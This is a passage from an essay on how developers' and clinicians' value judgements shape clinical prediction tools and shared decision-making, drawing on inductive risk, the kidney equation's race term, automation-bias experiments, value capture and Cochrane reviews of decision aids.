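Still, Jeffrey's proposal greatly reduces how many patients the developer's judgement affects. If the program outputs "no cancer" when the probability is 30%, it gives unsuitable advice to every woman whose own threshold is below 30%. If it instead reports the probability, but gives 30% when the true figure is 33%, it misleads only women whose thresholds lie between those figures.

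### Decisions made before the calculation

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) extended Rudner's argument to decisions that scientists make long before they accept a hypothesis or report a probability. One example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists fed rats dioxin for two years and then checked their livers for tumours. Pathologists reread the slides from the female rats in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 used a new classification system but still disagreed about some slides, which they settled by majority vote.

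A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer and risks regulation too weak to protect the public, while calling them all cancerous risks imposing needless costs on industry. After the 1990 reading, Maine relaxed its rules. Scientists often keep concern about such consequences from influencing a reading by hiding which animals received which dose. But the two higher doses caused liver damage visible under the microscope, which could reveal the dose, and most of the borderline growths were in those groups.

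Reporting a probability doesn't avoid this problem, because any probability of cancer calculated from the slides depends on how the pathologists classified them. More data would lower the risk of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s, so someone had to decide how much that lower risk was worth.

Douglas limits the argument in two ways. Values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they are not evidence themselves, so wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it. Values also matter little when the chance of error is tiny or when a mistake would harm nobody outside the laboratory, as in Douglas's example of research on beams of atoms, but clinical prediction rarely meets either condition.

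### Choices inside a clinical model

The program that read Ruth's and Maya's scans learned from labels too. Suppose 1,000 women scanned earlier had shadows like theirs. Biopsies found a clear cancer in 250 of them and a growth that pathologists disagree about in another 100. The program will report a 35% probability of cancer if the labels count those 100 growths as cancer and 25% if they don't, and either figure will be perfectly calibrated to the labels used.

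Ruth, with a threshold of 10%, would have a biopsy in either case, and Maya, with a threshold of 50%, would not. But for a woman with a threshold of 30%, whether she has a biopsy depends on the labels. Nobody asked her whether she would want to know about the disputed kind of growth, which might never harm her.

The time horizon can matter even more. In an invented example, 80% of patients are alive one year after an operation and 50% after five years, while a drug keeps 90% alive for one year and 30% for five. A program that predicts one-year survival ranks the drug first, and one that predicts five-year survival ranks the operation first, though both are accurate. A man who wants to be at his daughter's wedding next spring has reason to prefer the one-year ranking, while a woman with a newborn baby has reason to prefer the five-year ranking.

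Developers also choose which outcome counts as success. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, review AI programs that highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy. In a trial at 12 English hospitals, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 56.6% of procedures with the program and 48.4% without it. But in a Spanish screening programme, doctors found advanced growths in 34.8% of procedures with AI and 34.6% without. An analysis of 28 trials also found that doctors using AI removed more tissue that turned out to be harmless.

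Whether such a program works therefore depends partly on whether one counts all adenomas or only advanced ones. There is still little evidence on whether the programs prevent cancers or deaths, so better measurement could settle some of this, but not how many unnecessary removals a prevented cancer is worth.

Finally, like the value-flexible systems that McDougall proposes, a program can predict only the side effects that somebody chose to record.

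### The kidney equation

Yu and colleagues show how values enter even a short formula that few people would call AI. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, because measuring filtration directly is much harder. They use the estimate to diagnose kidney disease, choose drug doses, and decide who can receive or donate a kidney.

The equation's developers aimed to match the measured filtration rate as closely as possible. They fitted the equation mostly to data from Black and White participants, so nobody knew how well it worked for many other people. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black, which made the estimates more accurate by the developers' standard.

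It also raised the estimates for Black patients. Suppose a clinic considers patients for a transplant when their estimate is 20 or lower, and the race term raises a Black woman's estimate from 19 to 22. She will wait longer for a kidney, but her doctor might also be able to prescribe a drug that would be unsafe at an estimate of 19. An error in either direction can harm her, and which error is worse depends on the decision. This is the same problem as Jeffrey's vaccine example, except that both decisions concern the same patient.

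In 2020 major hospitals began to object that the race term delayed transplants and treated race as a biological fact. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, which its developers had designed to balance accuracy with fairness. If only accuracy had mattered, the accuracy gained by including the race term would have been enough reason to keep it.

People who disagreed about using race in the equations could still agree on how far off each equation was, because researchers could compare its results with measured filtration. They disagreed about what to do with an equation that was more accurate on average but had other drawbacks.

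### The growth-hormone case

The case of the 14-year-old boy involves two kinds of judgement. His level peaked at 8 nanograms per millilitre in a growth hormone test. Yu and colleagues give the lower limit of normal as 10 in the United States and 7 in many other countries, so whether he counts as deficient depends on where he lives. But they attribute at least as much of the controversy over treating him to how the people involved weigh the benefits and risks. They consider treatment uncontroversial for an eight-year-old with a very low level and a mutation that explains it.

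They gave GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, the older boy's case and asked it to respond as his doctor, his insurance company and his parents. Isaac Kohane, who co-wrote the article, later described a similar case in a talk. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that in that case GPT-4 recommended the hormone when told to act as a specialist in children's hormones, and gave a scientific rationale for refusing it when told to represent an insurer.

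Without the role, the answer would still not have been neutral, because the model's default recommendation depends on the text it learned from and on the people who rated its answers during training. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, the raters were a team of only about 40 contractors.

In this case, the medical facts stayed the same while the language model's recommendation changed with the values of whoever was supposed to be asking. This is sometimes taken to show that facts and values are inseparable in a language model, but it could equally show that they are separable, because a calculation with separate probabilities and utilities behaves the same way.

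A reader who sees only one answer can't tell what the role has changed. An insurer's rationale can cite accurate studies and leave out those that favour treatment. One could test this by asking the model, in each role, how many centimetres the boy is likely to gain and how likely each side effect is. If the figures stay the same, the roles have changed only how the model values the outcomes. If the model predicts less growth in the insurer's role, the insurer's interests have affected the prediction as well. Kohane estimates that a 3% fall in insurers' approvals could redirect billions of dollars.

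### How a displayed recommendation affects judgement

Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decision depends on people being able to look at a recommendation and still make up their own minds. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might become violent.

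The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random. They trained one version of a language model to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men, and another to treat all groups alike. Some participants saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only a flag if the model had identified a risk of violence, and no flag otherwise. The two versions and two formats made four groups, and a fifth group had no AI advice.

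Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-clinicians showed clear bias. With recommendations from the biased model, clinicians had 1.54 times the odds of calling the police if the man was Black rather than White, and 1.49 times the odds if he was Muslim. The biased flags had no such effect. The table shows the factor by which a suggestion to call the police multiplied the odds that participants would do so. A factor of 1 means no effect.

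| Form of the advice | Clinicians | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Recommendation, biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Given the instructions, a flag for violence implied the same action as a recommendation to call the police, so the difference in participants' responses came mostly from the wording. There is strong evidence that people followed recommendations more than flags, but weaker evidence that flags prevented racial bias, because the estimates for Black men in the two biased groups were 1.54 and 1.12, with wide and overlapping margins of error. The summaries also stated each man's race explicitly, which may have made participants more cautious.

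*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* cites an experiment in which incorrect AI recommendations made clinicians worse at choosing antidepressants than they were with no advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a proposed shift towards systems that organise information for clinicians without making recommendations.

But leaving out the recommendation may not be enough. Digital Health Insights reports a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* in which medical professionals judged how well a treatment worked for an imaginary disease. An AI had wrongly classified the patients as having high or low sensitivity to the treatment. The professionals tended to trust this classification, which is closer to evidence than to a recommendation, even when the results they saw contradicted it.

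These findings are a reason to worry about breast screening recommendations based on a fixed threshold. They matter less if the program has applied the patient's own threshold, because a clinician who defers to the program is then deferring to her values, provided the questionnaire recorded them correctly. None of these experiments involved patients choosing their own treatment, so they don't show whether someone like Ruth would mind a missed cancer less after seeing "no biopsy" on a screen.

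### Value capture

While a recommendation may influence one decision, a metric that people see every day may change what they want. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution or a device offers a simpler version of those values, usually a number. Value capture occurs when that version, exactly as given, comes to dominate the person's reasoning in that part of life.

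Nguyen describes a couple on a long holiday in Europe who wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and who cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their fitness trackers' daily targets. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

Using a metric isn't value capture if the person stays in charge of it. Someone might follow a step count for a few months, ask whether she feels better, and drop it if she doesn't. Nguyen contrasts this with people who still say they care about health but judge every day by their steps. A questionnaire about general values might miss this change, because their answers would stay the same.

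Much of the evidence comes from education. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied online discussions among future law students after a magazine began to rank American law schools. Students had previously compared the schools' missions and thought about what they wanted from a legal career, but now most seemed to care about the ranking itself. For some students this may simply have been prudent, since employers also care about the rankings. Prudence is a weaker explanation for the governments that became preoccupied with their place in the United Nations' Human Development Index, because a high place brought no concrete reward.

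In medicine, a woman with diabetes might start using an app that scores each day by how long her blood sugar stays within a target range. She wants more energy for her grandchildren. A year later, she might be skipping their birthday parties because eating cake would lower her score.

Nguyen argues that this is a problem even if someone chose the app freely, because values serve people best when they fit the person's character and circumstances. In Nguyen's view, people find that fit by trying out goals and noticing how their lives go. Nguyen, for example, was miserable trying to climb ever harder rock faces, and happier after switching to elegant routes. Someone who adopts a standard metric unchanged loses the chance to make such adjustments.

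Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong, since a simple target can motivate people who would otherwise do nothing. In medicine it may save lives. A man who ignored his blood pressure for years and then became obsessed with the reading may avoid a stroke.

Value capture would also weaken value congruence as a test of whether treatment fits the patient. If patients have learned to care most about survival because it is the only outcome their clinics show them, they will choose the treatment with the longest survival, and their choice will seem to match their values perfectly. Asking about their values just before they see a ranked list would not reveal the change, because it happened earlier. Researchers would have to follow patients for years and distinguish value capture from what people learn by living with an illness. Nguyen's main examples concern students, universities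 and app users, so it is unclear how often value capture happens to patients.

### Disclosing and contesting the choices

The argument from inductive risk and the examples from medicine make it hard to maintain that any clinical metric is neutral. But they don't show that a metric's value judgements must stay hidden or can't be changed.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) suggests how to make such judgements explicit. A model's test score supports a wider conclusion only when combined with further assumptions. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion if the evidence is weak. For example, a model's high score on past scans supports a claim about future scans if they come from the same population. To conclude that the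 model benefits patients, researchers must also assume that it predicts an outcome patients care about, and writing this assumption down allows patients to dispute it.

Dotan and Milli (2020) explain in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that when researchers treat a standard of success as purely technical, its values become the default without anyone choosing them. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li therefore want people who create such standards to document the values behind them.

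Developers can also find out whether a choice matters. They can train the breast program once with each set of labels and show a clinic both results. The clinician knows that the disputed growths make no difference to Ruth or Maya, and that a woman with a threshold of 30% needs to hear about them. Likewise, if one treatment ranks first at one, three and five years, the time horizon doesn't affect the ranking. If the order changes, the clinician can ask the patient which horizon she cares about.

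Nobody could ask every patient about every such choice, so someone has to decide which ones to raise. That decision is another value judgement, much as Rudner would have expected, but it does less harm than a hidden choice if the developer has already checked which choices change the recommendation.

People can contest a choice most easily when they can see it. Hospitals could object to the race term because it was an explicit part of a short equation. Yu and colleagues point out that nobody can trace how most large language models reach their answers, so critics have to test them from outside, for instance by giving a model the same case while assigning it different roles.

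Disclosure is also a limited remedy. *Just data?* points out that clinicians who know a program is biased may not know how far to discount its results. Its example is a program that checks for malignant moles that doctors have overlooked. If the program was trained on too little data from patients with dark skin, it may also miss their moles. Warning those patients that the program works less well for them would not improve its detection.

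## The view that patients work out what they want in conversation

Decision analysis needs utilities from the patient, but someone who has never been seriously ill may not have any. Many advocates of shared decision-making think patients often form their preferences while they discuss the options. If so, a questionnaire could not collect those preferences beforehand.

If they are right, timing matters more than it did in the earlier example, where the patient already knew how she valued a month on treatment A. If a patient works out that value during a consultation that starts with a list putting A first, the list may affect her answer. McDougall's complaint about discussing values only after the ranking is strongest for patients like her.

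### The steps of a shared decision

Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997) thought that shared decision-making was too loosely defined, and in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter* they proposed four conditions for it. At least the doctor and the patient take part, both share information, both try to build a consensus about the preferred treatment, and they agree on the treatment to carry out. Both must endorse that treatment, but they don't both have to think it is the best one.

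Charles, Whelan and Gafni (1999), in *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?*, divided treatment decisions into stages. First, the doctor describes the options and the patient explains what matters to her. Then they deliberate, and each says which treatment they prefer and why. Finally, they decide together. In the paternalistic model, the doctor deliberates and decides without the patient. In the informed model, the doctor supplies the facts but should not state a preference, because the patient deliberates and decides alone. A consultation can move from one model to another, for instance when a patient learns enough to decide for herself.

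In *Shared Decision Making*, Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012) turned these ideas into instructions for busy clinicians. Patients have initial preferences and develop informed ones through deliberation, which requires them to imagine states of health they have never experienced. They may need several visits and want to talk to their families in between.

*A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) sets out the current version of the model. In "team talk", the clinician explains that there is a choice, offers support and asks about the patient's goals. The 2012 version did not include the question about goals. In "option talk", the clinician and patient compare the harms and benefits of the alternatives. In "decision talk", the clinician asks what matters most to the patient for this decision and helps her reach a choice that reflects it. The clinician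 can go back to an earlier step at any time. The researchers consulted 19 experts, 153 people from interested groups and 316 doctors, but only seven of the 153 described themselves as patients.

Clinicians don't always keep to these steps. *Examining How Technology Supports Shared Decision-Making in Oncology Consultations* reports that cancer specialists liked the model but treated option talk and decision talk as one process. Combining the two may do little harm, since people react to options as they hear about them. Leaving out the goals is more serious, because the clinician then doesn't know which outcomes need explaining. In *How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?*, a study of meetings where specialists discussed cases with patients present, 78% of relevant remarks were option talk, 17% were decision talk and 5% were team talk.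 Counting remarks is a rough measure, since a good question about goals takes only a few seconds. But the staff also never explicitly invited patients to join the conversation.

### Four kinds of doctor and a ranked list

In some descriptions of shared decision-making, the doctor simply provides the facts and the patient provides the values. In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), Emanuel and Emanuel objected that this is the informed model "under a different label". They call the informed model "informative" and compare it with three others. The last column of the table applies their models to a program like Watson, which they did not discuss.

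| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's role | Likely use of a ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and the same as the doctor's | Guardian | Check that the first option is medically sound and recommend it |
| Informative | Fixed, and known to the patient | Technical expert | Explain the criterion and the figures, then let the patient choose |
| Interpretive | Unclear or conflicting | Counsellor | Set the order aside until the patient's priorities are clearer, then look for the option that fits |
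| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Friend or teacher | Discuss whether the criterion deserves so much weight, then recommend an option |

The Emanuels imagine how each doctor would talk to a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer that has not spread. She has recently divorced and gone back to work. The paternalistic doctor arranges radiation and urges chemotherapy, saying that a few months of hardship are worth it. The informative doctor sets out the survival figures and the conflicting studies of chemotherapy, and offers more information. After a longer conversation, the interpretive doctor suggests that radiation fits what she has said and that months of chemotherapy do not, given everything else she is dealing with. The deliberative doctor recommends radiation and a trial of chemotherapy, partly because the trial would help other women.

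The four doctors have the same medical evidence, but three recommend different treatments and the fourth makes no recommendation. A program that ranked the treatments by risk of recurrence might well produce the same recommendation as the paternalistic doctor. It could not arrive at the interpretive doctor's suggestion unless someone had entered information about the patient's divorce and job and what they meant to her.

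The Emanuels favour the deliberative model. They reject the informative model mainly because people are often unsure what they want and can revise their wishes on reflection. They find the interpretive model too restrictive because it doesn't let doctors argue with patients' values, as good doctors do when they urge smokers to quit.

The obvious objection to the deliberative model is that doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against the other things people care about, so the advice would depend on which doctor a patient saw. The Emanuels reply that patients already choose doctors partly for their values, as when a pregnant woman looks for an obstetrician who does few routine tests. But many cancer patients can't choose their specialist. The claim that patients work out their preferences in conversation needs only the interpretive model. The deliberative model adds that doctors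 should sometimes try to change those preferences, which is harder to defend.

### Experiments on framing

The best-known evidence that people lack settled preferences about treatment comes from McNeil and colleagues, in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. One version of the question gave these figures:

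| Out of 100 people | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Other participants were given the same results as numbers of deaths. For surgery, they read that 10 people would die during treatment, 32 would have died by one year and 66 by five years. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75% chose surgery when the figures described survivors and 58% when they described deaths. The wording affected the physicians as well as the patients and students.

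If a change of wording can reverse a choice, the choice hardly reflects a fixed view about surgery. But Macchi and Zulato suspected that many participants had misread the question. The 32 deaths by one year include the 10 during treatment, and the 66 include both, but a reader who takes each figure as new deaths would count 108 deaths among 100 people. The same mistake gives 101 deaths for radiation, so radiation looks safer even in the long run.

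The researchers first repeated the experiment with 150 Italian students, of whom 81.3% chose surgery when they read about survivors and 20.0% when they read about deaths. Medical and statistics students did no better than the rest. In a second experiment, some participants read clearer wording ("22 more will have died by one year"), and 73.3% of them chose surgery when they read about survivors and 71.1% when they read about deaths. In a third experiment, 430 people all read about deaths. More than half of those who saw the original wording said the numbers were wrong, compared with about one in nine of those who saw clearer versions.

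So misreading probably explains most of the reversal in these experiments, though it may not explain all of it. Only 45 people read each version of the clearer wording, so the difference between the versions has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. There could still be an effect as large as the original 17 points.

Framing also affects simpler questions. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) describes a survey of doctors in Geneva and recently hospitalised patients about a new drug. Some read that 96% of patients survived on the new drug and 94% on the old one. Others read that 4% died on the new drug and 6% on the old one. The same results can also be described as a one-third reduction in mortality. The wording influenced doctors about as much as patients, and people judged the drug most accurately when they saw all three descriptions together.

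People whose choices change with the wording may also be reacting sensibly. Gigerenzer (2014) argues that a doctor who says "90% survive" signals that surgery is a good idea, while one who says "10% die" signals the opposite. A patient who picks up the hint is taking advice the doctor hasn't openly given. Doctors who don't want to send such a signal can give both figures.

Framing experiments therefore give only limited support to the idea that patients construct their preferences. They show that people's answers are easy to change, but not that people start without values. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to risking immediate death. Radiation appeared to suit several of them better, even though surgery may offer higher five-year survival. Those patients seem to have had a definite fear before they were interviewed.

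Evidence that priorities change during an illness is also limited, since the brain tumour study by Hönikl and colleagues lost most of its patients before it ended. The Emanuels imagine a 65-year-old woman treated for leukaemia who has decided against more chemotherapy if the disease returns. It returns a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, and she is no longer sure. A program that applied her earlier answer would rank "no treatment" first. She wasn't mistaken when she gave that answer, but the coming birth has given her a new reason to live.

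### One prediction in two consultations

Suppose that Peter, who is 66 and has operable lung cancer, looks after his wife, who has dementia. A program predicts the figures in the table above for him and ranks the treatments by five-year survival, so surgery comes first. (The figures are from the 1982 experiment and don't describe modern treatment.)

In the first consultation, the doctor says there are two reasonable treatments and asks Peter what he is hoping for. Peter says he wants to beat the cancer. The doctor asks what would worry him most if things went badly, and Peter says he fears his wife would have to go into a home. Their daughter is moving back next summer and could take over her care then.

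The doctor brings in the prediction only now, starting with the first year. Of 100 people who have surgery, ten die during treatment and 32 are dead within a year. Of 100 who have radiation, none die during treatment and 23 are dead within a year. At five years, though, 34 of the surgery patients are alive, compared with only 22 of the radiation patients. Peter leans towards radiation. The doctor asks whether he would choose differently if someone could look after his wife sooner, and he says he would probably have the operation. They agree to ring his daughter before deciding.

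In the second consultation, the doctor begins with the screen, which shows 34% for surgery, 22% for radiation and a recommendation for surgery. Peter says he had better have the surgery. The doctor asks what matters most to him, and he says living as long as possible. When he hears that one person in ten dies during treatment, he accepts that risk to get the better option, and neither he nor the doctor mentions his wife.

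The doctor in the second consultation says nothing false, and the predictions are the same in both. But before Peter had said what he was afraid of, the ranking had determined which outcomes they discussed. A researcher who measured value congruence would find a perfect match, because Peter said he wanted a long life and chose the treatment with the highest five-year survival. The first consultation also produced an option that wasn't on the program's list, which was to arrange care for his wife and then operate.

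Surgery may still be right for Peter, and a good doctor could rescue the second consultation by asking about his life at home. Di Palma and colleagues recommend telling patients what a program contributed, whether it altered the proposal and which of its limitations matter in their case. If Peter had known that the list was based on five-year survival, he might have asked about the first year.

The example shows how the order could matter, but not how often it does. In the crisis-line experiment, a recommendation influenced clinicians far more than a flag did, so an effect on patients is plausible. Researchers could test this by randomly varying when the prediction appears. Goals can't always come first, because some patients can't say what they hope for until they know whether they have months or years to live. The doctor may need to give these patients a rough prognosis early, but can do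 so without showing them a ranking.

### Steering, delegation and lack of time

The doctor in the first consultation influenced Peter too. Another doctor might have asked about Peter's fear of hospitals, and that conversation might have led him to a different choice. Critics can fairly say that this kind of conversation replaces the program's influence with the doctor's.

The Emanuels admit that doctors with little time or talent for interpretation may impose their own values while claiming to articulate the patient's, and that an overwhelmed patient may go along with it. A doctor who guesses at what a patient wants may well be wrong, as many professionals in the laryngectomy study were. Doctors also often start with a proposal. *How parents derive their informed role preferences for end-of-life medical decision-making*, a review of interviews with parents of very sick babies, found truly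 open-ended deliberation in only two publications.

Doctors can reduce this problem by describing outcomes in terms of both survival and death. They can also state their own preference openly, as Charles and colleagues' model requires, so that the patient can allow for it. The Emanuels' interpretive doctor ends by asking "Do I understand you?" and offers to talk again in a few days. These steps don't guarantee neutrality, but they give the patient a chance to object.

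Some patients don't want to decide at all. Elwyn and colleagues point out that people may want to know their options without taking full responsibility, and that some fear being left to decide alone. Charles and colleagues accept that leaving the choice to the doctor can be a form of partnership, if doctor and patient have discussed the alternatives and explicitly agreed to it. The doctor still needs to know what the patient cares about. If Peter says "you decide" and the doctor then follows the list, the choice will be based on five-year survival and will take no account of his wife.

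Other patients can't take part, or can do so only with help. Elwyn and colleagues name low health literacy and difficulty with numbers as barriers. The presentation may be partly at fault, since many of Macchi and Zulato's participants understood the figures once someone had rewritten them. *Involvement of ICU families in decisions* notes that whether to limit intensive care depends partly on whether the patient would accept the quality of life that might follow. If he is unconscious, his relatives can report what he used to say, but talking to them develops their views rather than his. A newborn has never had views about treatment, so the parents' values have to be used instead. In these cases shared decision-making may still be the best procedure available, but not because it helps the patient work out what he wants.

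In an emergency, there may be no time for such a conversation. The Emanuels note wide agreement that doctors may act on their own judgement when waiting for consent could cause irreversible harm. Survival is then a sensible default, since most people would presumably want to survive and discuss their wishes later. The exception lasts only as long as the emergency, and most people with newly diagnosed cancer have at least a few days to think.

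Doctors in ordinary clinics are short of time too, but that is a problem of money and organisation. Charles and colleagues see no need for a long discussion of a rash with a simple, effective treatment. They think sharing decisions matters most in serious illness with several options and uncertain results, and they argue that health systems could change the incentives that discourage it.

### When a formed preference is the patient's own

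A preference can belong to a patient even if someone else helped to form it. People pick up many of their values from parents, friends and teachers, and few people would say this makes all their choices someone else's. Elwyn and colleagues rely on the idea of relational autonomy, which holds that people always make decisions within relationships and depend on one another. The Emanuels appeal to second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette and wish that she didn't. On their account, patients are autonomous when they examine their values, affirm the ones they want to act on and are free to do so. Other people can help patients examine their values without deciding for them.

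*What is Clinical Medicine?*, on the Blog of the APA, discusses the real case of Diane, who had leukaemia and a 25% chance of survival and declined treatment. Her doctor, Timothy Quill, had known her for years and had watched her overcome alcoholism and depression, so he expected her to change her mind. They met several times to talk it over, but she didn't change her mind, and he gradually came to think she was right. The story comes from Quill's own account. If it is accurate, Diane kept her preference through repeated questioning by someone she trusted who initially disagreed with her, which is good evidence that the preference was her own.

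Most patients could test their preferences in milder ways. They could look at the figures stated both as deaths and as survivors, wait a few days, or talk to someone who favours another treatment. A patient who chooses surgery after reading about survivors and radiation after reading about deaths has not yet formed a preference that anyone should act on. It is also a warning sign if a patient would abandon her choice on learning how the doctor had led her to it.

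These tests work less well when the same influence is present every time. If every specialist in a region starts with five-year survival, a second opinion will repeat the first. And if years of watching one number have changed what a patient cares about, as in Nguyen's value capture, she will judge her choice by those changed values and find nothing wrong with it.

The defence is harder to sustain when nobody has done anything wrong. Two honest doctors who ask different questions might lead Peter to opposite decisions, and he might calmly endorse either one a month later. Either choice would be his own, but his values would then fit both treatments equally well, so nobody could use them to determine which would have benefited him more.

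## Whether shared decision-making changes care in practice

Trials can test whether patients who get help with a decision understand it better, and whether they then choose what they say they want. No trial could establish which of Peter's two possible choices was more truly his own. Researchers have run more than 200 trials of decision aids, which are easier to assign to patients at random than good conversations are.

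*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reviews 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. It was published by Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The trials covered 71 decisions, such as those about heart treatment, cancer screening and joint replacement. Each compared a decision aid with usual care, which could mean a general leaflet or nothing.

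| What the trials measured | Difference with a decision aid | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 | High |
| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 | Moderate |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's values | 7.9 points lower | 55 | High |
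| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% fewer people | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

The knowledge result is the easiest to trust, because the questions have right answers. The two rows about feelings use a decisional conflict score, which measures how unsure a person feels about a choice. For example, in *A randomized controlled trial to evaluate innovative decision support* (2025), a trial of decision support for preventing falls, patients who had the support scored 27.4 and the others 39.1. But people can feel sure for bad reasons. Peter would probably have scored low after his second consultation, because he thought the screen had settled the matter.

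Decision aids take up little of a clinician's time. When patients used one before the appointment, the consultation was three minutes shorter on average, but with only five trials, the true effect could be anywhere from eight minutes shorter to two minutes longer. When doctor and patient used the aid together, the consultation took 1.5 minutes longer, a more precise estimate with a range of 0.8 to 2.2 minutes. At that rate, a doctor who used an aid with 20 patients a day would need another half an hour.

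Results also vary a lot around an average over 71 decisions. *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement* reports a 2026 trial among people with severe arthritis of the hip or knee. Consultations took longer with the aid, but the share of patients who were well informed was 58% in both groups. The researchers call their findings inconclusive, partly because nobody has established how large a difference on their questionnaires would matter to patients. In an earlier Canadian trial of 142 people with arthritis, those with an aid scored 71% on knowledge, compared with 47% for those without one. An aid presumably adds less where clinics already explain the options well.

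There is less evidence on health. The 2014 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* reported no apparent difference in patients' general health or in their specific condition, based on 11 studies of each outcome. *Humanization interventions in primary health care* describes a later review of 53 aids for use during consultations, which found no significant clinical differences in diabetes, statin treatment, depression or osteoporosis.

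These results suggest that decision aids don't harm patients, but average health is a poor test of whether they work. Suppose the thirty patients in the earlier example would all have taken treatment A, but an aid led the ten who most minded its side effects to choose B. In a trial that measured only survival, the aid would appear harmful because mean survival would fall from 24 to 22 months, even though all ten would be better off by their own values.

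### How researchers score value congruence

The result most relevant to fixed metrics, on whether people's choices match their values, is also the least certain. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a summary for the public, explains that confidence is only moderate because so few of the trials measured this. About one in ten did, whereas half measured knowledge, so research on this remedy for proxy metrics has mostly relied on proxies too.

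Value congruence is a proxy too, because nobody can directly observe whether a treatment fits a person's values. In a screening trial, researchers might ask people whether they think the test is a good idea for them, then count a match when someone in favour has it or someone against it doesn't. In a trial of knee surgery, they might ask patients to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they want pain relief and how much they want to avoid an operation.

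Whether a treatment counts as matching a patient's preferences depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a woman rates pain relief at 9 and avoiding surgery at 6, and has her knee replaced. This is a match under a rule that goes by the higher rating, but a mismatch under one that treats any rating above 5 for avoiding surgery as a preference against it. Neither rule takes into account how she would trade one goal against the other.

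Some researchers use their study data to build a statistical model that predicts a patient's treatment from her ratings, and count a match when she has the treatment it predicts. But if surgeons at the clinic talk most people with severe pain into an operation, the model will predict operations for people with severe pain, and the researchers will count those operations as what the patients wanted.

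In some trials, a choice counts as a match only if the person also knows enough about the options. An aid can therefore raise the number of matches without changing anyone's treatment. Suppose 80 of 100 people in each of two groups choose the option that fits their ratings. With usual care, 40 of those 80 pass the knowledge test, and with the aid, 70 do. The aid has produced 1.75 times as many informed matches, the same ratio as in the Cochrane review, but no more people have the treatment that suits them. More people understand their options, which has some value but is a different benefit.

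A ratio is also hard to interpret without the starting level. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* includes only one study that measured the match between choices and values. The match was 92.7% in the comparison group and 94.2% with the aid, so no aid could have come near a ratio of 1.75.

*Clarifying Values*, a 2021 review of 33 articles, examines exercises in which people explicitly state what matters to them, for example by rating or ranking their goals. Compared with no exercise, or with just encouraging people to think about their values, these exercises reduced the share of choices that didn't match people's values by 4 percentage points. The most effective was multicriteria decision analysis, which scores each option using the weights a person gives to different goals. This supports the idea of a value-flexible ranking, but the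 result may partly reflect how matches were measured. A program that adds up people's ratings will tend to steer them toward the option that a researcher, adding up similar ratings, counts as a match.

A clinic paid for high congruence scores could easily raise them by asking patients about their values after the decision, when most would describe goals that fit their choice. It could also leave out questions about goals that its usual treatment serves badly.

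### What observers see in consultations

In trials, researchers arrange for patients to receive a decision aid. To find out how much clinicians involve patients in ordinary consultations, observers listen to recordings and score them with an instrument called OPTION. The original version lists 12 things a clinician can do to involve a patient. Observers score each from 0 to 4 and convert the total to a scale of 0 to 100.

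In *Assessments of the extent to which health-care providers involve patients*, Couët, Desroches and colleagues (2013) reviewed 33 studies that used OPTION. The average score was 23 where nobody had taken special steps to encourage shared decisions. Few clinicians consistently tried to involve patients, and even fewer adjusted care to patients' preferences.

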